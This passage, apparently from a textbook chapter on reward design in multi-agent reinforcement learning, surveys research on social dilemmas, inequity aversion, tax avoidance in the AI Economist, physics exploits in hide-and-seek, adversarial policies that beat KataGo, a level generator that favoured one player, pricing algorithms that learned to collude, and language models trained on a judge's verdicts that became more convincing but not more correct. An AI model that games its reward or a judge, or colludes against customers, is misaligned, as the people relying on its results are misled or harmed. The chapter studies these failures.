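Defecting earns an agent one more point than cooperating, whatever its partner does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the pair earns 2 points when it could have earned 6.

### Is a social dilemma a misspecified reward?

If one designer wrote both agents' rewards and wanted the highest total, the rewards are misspecified. An agent that defects on a cooperating partner raises its own reward from 3 to 4 but lowers the total from 6 to 4, so its reward and the total are a hackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define it. The designer could remove the conflict with a shared reward or a difference reward.

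A misspecified reward doesn't always lead to specification gaming, though. Two defectors earn 1 point each, a poor score even by their own rewards. A lone defector is closer to gaming because it gets the highest reward in the table at its partner's expense. Dilemmas in which some agents free-ride on others' work therefore resemble gaming more than dilemmas in which every agent earns a low reward.

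One argument against calling the rewards misspecified is that the agents may have different owners. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, expect that machine agents will often act for particular people while affecting others. In one of their examples, a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car would make room, but only if the first car commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane. Each car's reward may describe exactly what its passengers want. A shared reward would make each car serve strangers as much as its owner, and it isn't clear who would have the authority to impose one. The remedies that Dafoe and colleagues discuss don't change the owners' interests. They include better communication, binding commitments and institutions such as congestion pricing.

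Individual rewards that produce a bad group outcome are misspecified in some systems but not in others, and the same simulated game can represent either kind. If one company runs all the robots in a warehouse, such rewards are misspecified. If six companies share the warehouse, the same rewards may be accurate, and the problem may be the rules for using the aisles.

A planner acting for the group still has to decide what counts as a good outcome for it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) adds up all agents' returns, but mentions other measures, including one based on the worst-off agent. In the table, the total return is higher with one defector than with two (4 against 2), but the worst-off agent does better with two (1 against 0). The agents may also be the wrong group to consider, as when competing sellers cooperate at their customers' expense.

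### Fighting over apples

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single action. In a Markov game, it is a property of a whole policy. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, carried the idea over by sorting trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones and playing them against each other. Let $R$ be an agent's average return when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $T$ when it alone defects and $S$ when it alone cooperates. The game is a *sequential social dilemma* if

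$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and at least one of two temptations exists: greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). The condition $2R > T + S$ rules out games in which the agents would do better by taking turns at exploiting each other.

Leibo and colleagues trained independent DQN agents for 40 million steps in *Gathering*, a game in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. A collected apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself while the other is gone. Across different settings, agents fired often when apples were scarce or when removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful.

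Frequent firing doesn't show that the group lost anything, because if one agent could collect nearly all the apples alone, removing the other would barely change the total. Better evidence comes from pairing peaceful policies, learned where apples were plentiful, with aggressive ones, learned where apples were scarce. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

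Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in *Gathering*. In a second game, *Wolfpack*, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one of them catches it, and larger networks led to more joint hunting. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to more capable agents learning harder behaviour, whether or not it helps the group. In their account, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

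### Harvest

In the game *Harvest*, players share a stock of apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which an empty spot with at least three apples within two cells has a 5 per cent chance per step of growing a new one, which takes 20 steps on average. With only one apple nearby, the average rises to 200 steps, and with none, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

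Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained groups of independent DQN agents on an earlier version, in which a beam removes its target for 25 steps. Learning went through three stages:

- For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and became somewhat better at finding apples. The stock stayed healthy and the group collected a lot.
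- They then became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
- From about episode 1,500, they learned to remove their rivals with the beam. With fewer agents harvesting at a time, the stock recovered, and the total rose slightly above its original level.

A single agent on a small map learned an almost optimal, sustainable way of harvesting. That fits the central-controller test, because an agent that bears the whole cost of an empty map has a reason to leave some apples. (One harvester also puts less pressure on the stock than twelve, so the comparison isn't exact.)

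Whether the last stage is a success depends on what the designer measures. Perolat and colleagues tracked four things: the total collected, how equally the agents shared it, how late in the episode they were still collecting, and how much of the time they were free of the beam. The total recovered while the agents spent less and less time free of the beam, so a designer who looked only at the total would have seen a healthy commons and missed the fighting that maintained it. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. When they gave it to only one agent out of twelve, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more than they did.

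### Cleanup and inequity aversion

In *Cleanup*, agents have to contribute to a shared resource instead of limiting what they take from it. Apples grow in a field only while a separate river is clean enough, and waste enters the river continually. Cleaning takes an agent away from the field, so each agent does best by eating while others clean. The rules vary between studies. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the agents' policies as programs, an agent also loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam, which strengthens the incentive to leave cleaning to others.

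Hughes and colleagues used a standard actor-critic method to train groups of five agents on Cleanup and Harvest. With individual rewards, the agents did not reach a good group outcome in either game. The researchers did not simply train every agent on the group's total reward because agents with a shared reward become lazy and fit their behaviour to the particular partners they train with, and because in practice an agent may not have access to the others' rewards. They also wanted to study how cooperation arises among individuals.

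Their repair borrows a model of fairness from economics. An *inequity-averse* agent loses reward when its return differs from the others':

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents. The weight $\alpha$ penalises being behind, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and $\beta$ penalises being ahead, which they compare to guilt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a lone defector is 4 points ahead, so its adjusted reward is $4 - 4\beta$. When $\beta$ exceeds 1/4, this is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium. In a longer game, two agents rarely eat at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals that give older rewards less weight.

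With the guilt term, two agents in each group of five ended up doing most of the cleaning in Cleanup, and the group's return was high. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. The envy term didn't help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that took too many.

The inequity penalty helps partly because it arrives almost at once, while the damage from overharvesting appears long after the harvest. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

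### Equality at everyone's expense

An inequity-averse reward is another proxy, and an agent can increase it by reducing other agents' rewards. In these games, a fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. Suppose one of five agents is 10 points behind one rival and level with the other three. With $\alpha = 5$, among the values that worked best, the envy penalty subtracts $5/4 \times 10 = 12.5$ from the agent's adjusted reward. Fining the rival removes this penalty, but the agent loses 1 point and incurs a new envy penalty of 3.75 because it is now a point behind the other three. Its adjusted reward rises by 7.75, while the group's actual total falls by 51.

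Hughes and colleagues found that Harvest groups in which envious agents fined others ate far more apples but lost huge amounts of reward to the fines. They also built a small game in which two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples can press a button that removes the other's remaining apples, but gains none itself. Envious agents pressed the button, while agents trained on ordinary rewards ignored it. The fines in Harvest at least protected the stock of apples, but pressing the button only reduced the difference between the two agents.

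Guilt wastes less but is easy to exploit. It worked in Cleanup only when a large proportion of the group had it, and in the successful groups every agent had it. An agent without the guilt term can leave the cleaning to those that have it, so if agents had different owners, each owner would have an incentive to remove the term. Guilt is therefore better suited to a team controlled by one designer.

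### Payments between agents

Payments between agents can change the incentives even if no agent cares about equality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a lone defector has to pay its partner 1.5 points. The defector then keeps 2.5, less than the 3 it would get for cooperating, and the lone cooperator gets 1.5, more than the 1 it would get for defecting. Cooperation is now better whatever the partner does, and when both cooperate, neither pays anything. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that learn what to pay one another by estimating how a payment would change the recipient's later behaviour.

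Agents can game reward transfers if the giver doesn't lose what it gives. Two agents that can each grant the other a point per step will then each earn a point per step without doing anything else. Subtracting each transfer from the giver's reward fixes this, because transfers then leave the total reward unchanged.

Choosing what triggers the payment is harder. If agents in Cleanup were paid for each use of the cleaning beam, they could fire at clean water. Paying for each piece of waste removed would prevent this, but cleaners might then prefer to keep the river dirty. In Hughes's version, new waste appears on half of all steps until the river is saturated. To hold the waste at any steady level below saturation, cleaners must remove one piece every two steps on average, so they earn the same whether the river is nearly clean or nearly saturated. They have no reason to work toward a cleaner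 river for the payment, even though apples grow much faster beside one, and waste is easier to find when there is more of it. A payment based on how clean the river is would avoid this problem.

Threats can also become profitable. If agents in Gathering could transfer reward to a rival to stop it from firing its beam, the rival would have an incentive to be aggressive, because it would receive nothing if it never fired.

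### Moving income to avoid tax

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) simulated agents that gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. A planner, also trained by reinforcement learning, sets the tax rate for each income band and shares the revenue equally among the agents. Its objective is the product of equality and productivity, which the learned taxes improved by 16 per cent compared with taxes set by a well-known formula from economics.

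Some agents learned to alternate between periods of high and low income, which lowered their tax. This works when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40 per cent on the first 50 coins earned in a period and 10 per cent on the rest. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 20 + 20 = 40. If it delays its sales and earns all 100 in the second period, it pays 20 + 5 = 25. When rates rise with income, an agent pays less by spreading its income evenly.

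The agents did well by their own rewards, which covered after-tax income and the effort of earning it. If those rewards represent the interests of real taxpayers, nothing is wrong with them. The weak part of the specification is the tax schedule, which treats each period separately. The planner trained alongside agents that could learn to avoid tax, so the 16 per cent gain already allows for some avoidance. A planner that had tuned its taxes to fixed behaviour would not have been protected against it.

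### Melting Pot

Agents that trained together may cooperate only with each other, a problem also seen in Hanabi. Melting Pot, a collection of games from DeepMind, tests agents with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test situations, and it now has more than 250. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the physical environment, so the test isolates how they deal with other agents.

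Trivedi and colleagues ran a contest with four of the games, including a seven-player Cleanup and a sixteen-player relative of Harvest. They tested the entries in 51 situations that the teams had not seen. The submitted agents were the majority in some situations, where they had to cope with a few visitors, and were the visitors themselves in others. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best existing baseline.

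The score was the average return of the submitted agents, so the other players' returns did not count. A submitted agent placed in a group that already cleaned the river could score well by only eating apples. The organisers chose situations in which agents could help the group while pursuing their own goals, but the score didn't require them to help. Situations with a majority of submitted agents partly corrected for this, because a population of free riders would run out of apples.

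In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined what the scores had measured. The organisers had labelled each situation with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each entry to estimate its performance in situations that did and did not require each ability. The higher-scoring entries did notably better than the others in situations that did not require these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winner used a hand-written policy tailored to each game.

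Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have exploited a weakness in the evaluation. If so, the contest score was a proxy for cooperation, and the teams' designers, rather than their agents, gamed it. The evidence is suggestive at best. Good results in situations that require no social ability could reflect general competence. Several labels applied to few situations, and the model included only seven of the original sixteen labels, partly because some were duplicates.

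A high Melting Pot score may also come from a game that poses no dilemma. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports a new method that beat the others tested on a two-player mining game from the collection, but that game has a cooperative objective. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference that tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners in situations where interests partly conflict. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) is more useful for studying the rewards themselves, because it lets researchers change the type of reward while keeping the environment fixed and supplies known equilibria to compare trained agents with.

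### How much a small error can cost

Even a designer who has chosen the right kind of reward will get some of the numbers slightly wrong. Suppose every agent's proxy reward is within $\varepsilon$ of its true reward at every step. Write $U_i$ for agent $i$'s true expected return and $\hat U_i$ for its proxy return. Since later steps count for less, the errors add up to at most

$$|\hat U_i(\pi) - U_i(\pi)| \le \varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

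for any joint policy $\pi$. Now let $\pi$ be a Nash equilibrium of the proxy game, and let agent $i$ consider switching to another policy $\pi_i'$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) &\le \hat U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \\
&\le \hat U_i(\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \\
&\le U_i(\pi) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.
\end{aligned}$$

The middle step holds because $\pi$ is an equilibrium of the proxy game, and the other two apply the bound on the errors. Therefore, no agent can gain more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in true return by changing only its own policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 2 points, compared with a return of 100 for an agent that earns 1 point per step.

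This sounds reassuring, but the bound concerns what one agent could gain by switching. It doesn't limit how much the group loses. Consider a game played once, with these true rewards:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.9 |
| **Agent defects** | 2.9, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because an agent that defected alone would get 2.9 instead of 3. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If the designer mistakenly adds 0.2 to a lone defector's reward, that agent gets 3.1, and defecting becomes the better choice whatever its partner does. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, and the total reward falls from 6 to 2. In Leibo's terms, the true game has fear but no greed, and the error adds greed.

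The bound still holds, because with a single step it allows a gain of up to 0.4, and an agent that abandons mutual defection in the true game gains nothing. Mutual defection is an exact equilibrium, but it reduces the group's reward by two thirds.

A single controller that maximises the sum of the same faulty rewards loses nothing, because it chooses mutual cooperation, which totals 6, over one defector (3.1) or two (2). The designer would have to overstate the lone defector's reward by more than 3.1 to change that choice, whereas overstating it by more than 0.1 destroys the cooperative equilibrium. If the summed reward for $n$ agents is off by at most $n\varepsilon$ per step, the same argument limits the controller's loss in total return to $2n\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

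The example overstates the difference for agents that learn from scratch. Under the true rewards, if the partner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $3p$ and defecting earns $2.9p + (1 - p)$, so cooperating is better only when $p$ exceeds 10/11. Agents that start at random would probably end up defecting even with the true rewards. The error does more damage to agents that already cooperate and continue training.

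Inequity aversion could fix this particular mistake. A guilt weight of 0.05, the value that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, reduces the lone defector's reward from 3.1 points to 2.945 and makes cooperation an equilibrium again. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and would stop being one only if a lone defector had to give its partner more than 1 point.

### Rewards learned from preferences

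Designers who can't write down a reward may learn one from people's judgments. People compare two recordings of the agents' behaviour, and a model learns rewards that explain their choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with several agents and a fixed set of comparisons. They assume that, for agent $i$, the chance of preferring recording $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is

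$$\frac{e^{r_i(\tau)}}{e^{r_i(\tau)} + e^{r_i(\tau')}},$$

where $r_i(\tau)$ is the agent's total reward in the recording.

Learning small differences this way takes many comparisons. In the game above, an agent prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone by 0.1 points, so the formula gives that choice a probability of only 52.5 per cent. Distinguishing this from a coin toss by two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons of those two outcomes. The preference cannot be learned this way if the recordings never include an agent defecting alone.

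For a single agent, data about the best policy can be enough, because a cautious algorithm can stay close to what it has seen. Zhang and colleagues proved that this fails with several agents. Their counterexample uses two games in which one player tries to raise a payoff and the other tries to lower it:

| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
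| **Down** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The row player wants a high payoff. The equilibrium is (up, left) in game 1 and (down, right) in game 2. Suppose the data contain only those two outcomes. Each pays 0.5 in either game, so it is impossible to tell from the data which game the agents are playing. The *Nash gap* is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone. If the row player chooses up with probability $x$ and the column player chooses left with probability $y$, the gap is $1 - (x+y)/2$ in game 1 and $(x+y)/2$ in game 2. These gaps add up to 1, so any joint policy has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games.

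The data are missing what happens when one player departs from the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues proved that an approximate equilibrium can be found from data that include an equilibrium and every such departure, a condition they call *unilateral coverage*. With ten agents and five actions each, a single decision has 9,765,625 joint actions, but unilateral coverage requires only 41 of them, the equilibrium and the 40 departures from it by one agent. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this work to data that someone has partly falsified, and describes unilateral coverage as both necessary and sufficient for a meaningful guarantee.

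Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea, using simulated rather than human preferences. They mixed recordings of four kinds of team: all experts, experts with one weaker member, all weaker agents, and agents acting at random. The table shows the mix and the average return in Overcooked and in a task where each agent must guide the other to a target.

| Experts : one weaker member : all weaker : random | Overcooked | Guiding task |
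|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 238.9 | −18.9 |
| 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| Experts only | 3.4 | −29.0 |

Expert recordings alone were the worst data in both tasks. In Overcooked, replacing some of them with recordings of teams with one weaker member raised the return from 35 to 222. A second algorithm showed a similar pattern, while a third scored zero on every mix except the most varied. In the guiding task, the agents needed only random behaviour as extra data, so the support for unilateral coverage specifically comes mostly from Overcooked. In a chasing game that required precise movement, the amount of expert data mattered more than variety.

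A learned reward can also favour the wrong behaviour. Zhang and colleagues warn that expert teams often open with a characteristic move, and that the model may reward this move instead of the work that follows. They also penalised agents for actions that were rare in the data. Without that penalty, agents in Overcooked scored zero even with the most varied recordings. The agents may have sought out situations where the learned reward was too high, though errors in their value estimates could have had the same effect.

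Like the error bound, the theory of coverage guarantees an approximate equilibrium but not a good one. In the game with the 2.9-point defector, recordings of mutual defection and of lone cooperators cover the defection equilibrium and every departure from it by a single agent. An algorithm could learn from these recordings that mutual defection is stable and return it as the answer. To learn that mutual cooperation is also stable, it would need recordings of both agents cooperating and of each one defecting alone.

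## Rewards for beating an opponent

In a contest between two players, whatever one side wins, the other loses. Designing a reward seems easiest in this case, because winning seems to be the whole objective. Agents can also learn easily from this reward in self-play, because even a beginner wins about half its games against a copy of itself.

### What "win" leaves out

A game is *zero-sum* if the players' rewards always add up to zero. With two players, no change of joint policy can then benefit both. Every Nash equilibrium of a finite game of this kind also gives player 1 the same expected return, the *minimax value*

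$$v = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} U_1(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

which is the most that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent. Bad equilibria like the idle chefs' therefore cannot occur.

Training usually stops short of an equilibrium, however. The *exploitability* of player 2's policy is the amount by which the best possible opponent would beat the minimax value:

$$\max_{\pi_1} U_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) - v.$$

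Self-play results don't show how exploitable a policy is. A policy that plays both sides of a symmetric game wins half the time, however weak or strong it is. Beating earlier versions doesn't prove progress either. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent could switch from always playing rock to always playing paper, then to always playing scissors, then back to rock. Each new version would beat the previous one every time, but all of them would be as exploitable as a policy can be.

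A reward for winning doesn't specify how an agent should win, which opponents it should be able to beat, or whose version of the rules applies.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything. At each step after that, the hiders earn +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite.

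The first builds had no outer boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's post about the project, reports that endless running with a box happened only "in rare cases". The designers then enclosed the space and added a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

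After that, the two sides took turns to improve:

| Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the fort on top of a box |
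| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected locked ramps to be the last stage. Seekers then learned to surf by climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box, grabbing it and moving, which carried the box along with them. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when their feet are off the ground. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made the physics engine pass it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

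The reward had no term for either surfing or building forts. Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of six stages of progress and also list it among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment. Surfing would have been a fine solution if the designers had wanted only good hiding and seeking within the simulator, but they wanted skills that would make sense in a physical world. Correcting the physics engine would end the surfing without any change to the reward, so the fault lies in the environment.

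### Why rivals keep finding loopholes

An agent can stop improving once it reliably beats a fixed opponent, but not if its opponent is also learning. Each defence also raises the value of a loophole. In hide-and-seek, if the hiders sit in a secure fort for all 144 rewarded steps, the seekers earn −144. If a seeker happens to find a way in and keeps the hiders in view for the last 44 steps, the seekers earn −100 + 44 = −56, a gain of 88 points. The same trick would gain very little against hiders who run about in the open, because the seekers already see them most of the time.

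Competition can also suppress an exploit, as when the hiders responded to surfing by locking the boxes. But an opponent learns to do this only if the exploit lowers its own reward and a workable countermeasure exists. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. The seekers could not counter hiders who ran away forever, so the designers had to intervene.

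A reward for winning can leave the method open, as a variant of the game shows. Seekers earned 3 points for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move, and boxed them in. Penalizing hiders for going near the walls after this opening phase did not prevent this. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the hiders stayed in the middle and used a long box to push the seekers from a distance. This strategy took about twice as much training to appear.

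### Beating a superhuman Go program

In hide-and-seek both sides kept learning, but an *adversarial policy* is trained to beat a particular opponent that has stopped learning. Gleave and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 with simulated robots in contests of physical skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that the adversary could often win these contests just by getting its victim to move slightly differently. Those victims were well below human ability, so their fragility was not very surprising.

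Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by searching ahead; the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. It claimed a corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, which was far ahead by any ordinary judgement, passed before capturing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the adversary won under the scoring rules.

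Many Go players considered this a technicality. At the end of a game, people normally agree which stones are dead and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules used in computer Go leave them on the board, so an area that contains stray enemy stones counts for neither side. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* argued that KataGo would have won under human rules, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules and that they set it to use them. KataGo's network also receives the current rules as an input.

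KataGo lost under the rules in force, but people who use it as a playing partner may well prefer a program that passes once the result is obvious. For them, its defeat is weak evidence about the skill they care about. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, did not depend on scoring. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

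| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | None | 100% |
| Repaired | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million visits it takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The minimax value of Go is a 50 per cent win rate for a player that takes each colour half the time. A 97.3 per cent win rate against KataGo over both colours would therefore mean that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

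One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help. People also used the attack to beat several other leading programs, so the weakness is not specific to one network.

### Defences that work until the next attack

KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to a small fraction of its training games, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the improved networks. They also tried their own, more thorough defence, training attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds.

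| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's network of December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's network of May 2024, also trained on both attacks above | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
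| The same | Ring attack by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The defences worked against earlier attacks. In each of the nine rounds, the defender soon beat the previous attacker more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits. But the last adversary in the table needed less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, and it used a variation of the attack that the training had targeted. Human players find the variations similar and about equally easy to stop.

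Tseng and colleagues then replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the new program was just short of superhuman and still lost to the original ring attack. The researchers therefore suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may never have an incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge. KataGo switched its own self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. Its updates report stronger and more efficient play but mention no tests against these attacks.

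Wang and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods by training a fresh opponent against each finished policy, and found almost all of the policies harder to exploit than one that had trained alone. Because that policy had never trained against an opponent, the comparison doesn't show that a population beats ordinary self-play. *GARIP* (2026) compared methods of self-play on four board games. Its own method ties the learner to a running average of its past policies. This helped in games where plain self-play cycles between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, but in a game without such cycles, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit. On an 11-by-11 board of the connection game Hex, a fresh opponent won 89 to 96 per cent of games against every method.

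### Gaming or good play?

A tennis player who serves to an opponent's weak backhand is playing well. Whether the Go adversaries were also playing well depends on what their designers wanted. The adversaries' reward suited Wang and colleagues' goal, because they wanted to find KataGo's weaknesses and the adversaries found them.

Wins against KataGo would be a misaligned proxy reward for a designer who wanted a strong Go player. Human amateurs beat both adversaries but have almost no chance against KataGo. Moving from an amateur's policy to an adversary's therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true return, which makes the two reward functions hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues use this cycle to distinguish exploiting a weakness from playing better Go.

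KataGo lost because it had learned a way of judging groups of stones that was good enough when it played itself but failed against a different opponent. It wasn't gaming its reward, since losing a ring of stones earned it nothing.

Gaming becomes more likely when a fallible judge decides who has done well. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained language models on their own answers, using a language model's verdicts as the reward. The judge's approval rose by 0.14 (on a scale from 0 to 1) while accuracy stayed flat. When the reward was an exact match with the correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.03 but the judge's approval didn't rise. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy and, on average, shorter than before, so length and formatting alone don't explain its approval.

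### A level generator that took sides

Some training methods use rivalry to produce suitable tasks. In PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, one agent generates levels and two others, the *protagonist* and the *antagonist*, play them. If $U_A(\ell)$ and $U_P(\ell)$ are the antagonist's and protagonist's returns on level $\ell$, the generator and the antagonist both try to maximise

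$$U_A(\ell) - U_P(\ell),$$

while the protagonist tries to minimise it. An impossible level earns the generator nothing, because both players fail. The best levels for the generator are ones that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet, which should be just what the protagonist needs to practise.

Dennis and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot. In this test, the generator changed the resistance of the robot's joints during the episode. According to Dharna and colleagues, the generator appeared to distinguish between the two players, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist, and training failed.

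The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, so it gains by helping the antagonist and hindering the protagonist. If both players face the same moderate forces, and the antagonist scores 8 and the protagonist 5, the generator's reward is 3. If it can help the antagonist score 10 and hold the protagonist to 0, its reward is 10, and the protagonist learns nothing useful. This is specification gaming by all three tests used earlier, since a single controller of the generator and antagonist would do the same.

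Dennis and colleagues did not establish how the generator told the players apart. The two may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current position showed which player was controlling it. The antagonist may also have learned to return to positions that the generator could recognise, but there is little evidence that it actively cooperated, and favouritism by the generator alone would have produced the same gap in scores. In the original design, both players face an identical level. If the generator had been required to fix its forces in advance and apply the same ones to both players, it could not have favoured either.

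### Sellers that stop undercutting each other

Markets also rely on rivalry, since a seller can undercut a competitor that charges too much and take its customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), sellers repeatedly set prices using *Q-learning*, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for each action. The sellers could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

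The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section shows why punishment can work. Let "cooperate" mean a high price and "defect" a low one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If both then charge low prices for one round before returning to high ones, it earns 1 instead of 3 in that round, a loss of 2 discounted by $\gamma$. Undercutting doesn't pay if

$$2\gamma \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma \ge 0.5.$$

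The punishment is credible because neither seller can gain by raising its price alone while the other charges a low one.

Dharna and colleagues report a similar result from research on cooperation. Agents trained independently on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma kept defecting. Agents that took account of how their actions would change the other agent's learning discovered tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and defects only after the other player does. The result surprised the researchers. Cooperation in that game harms no one outside it, but when sellers in a market cooperate to keep prices high, customers pay more.

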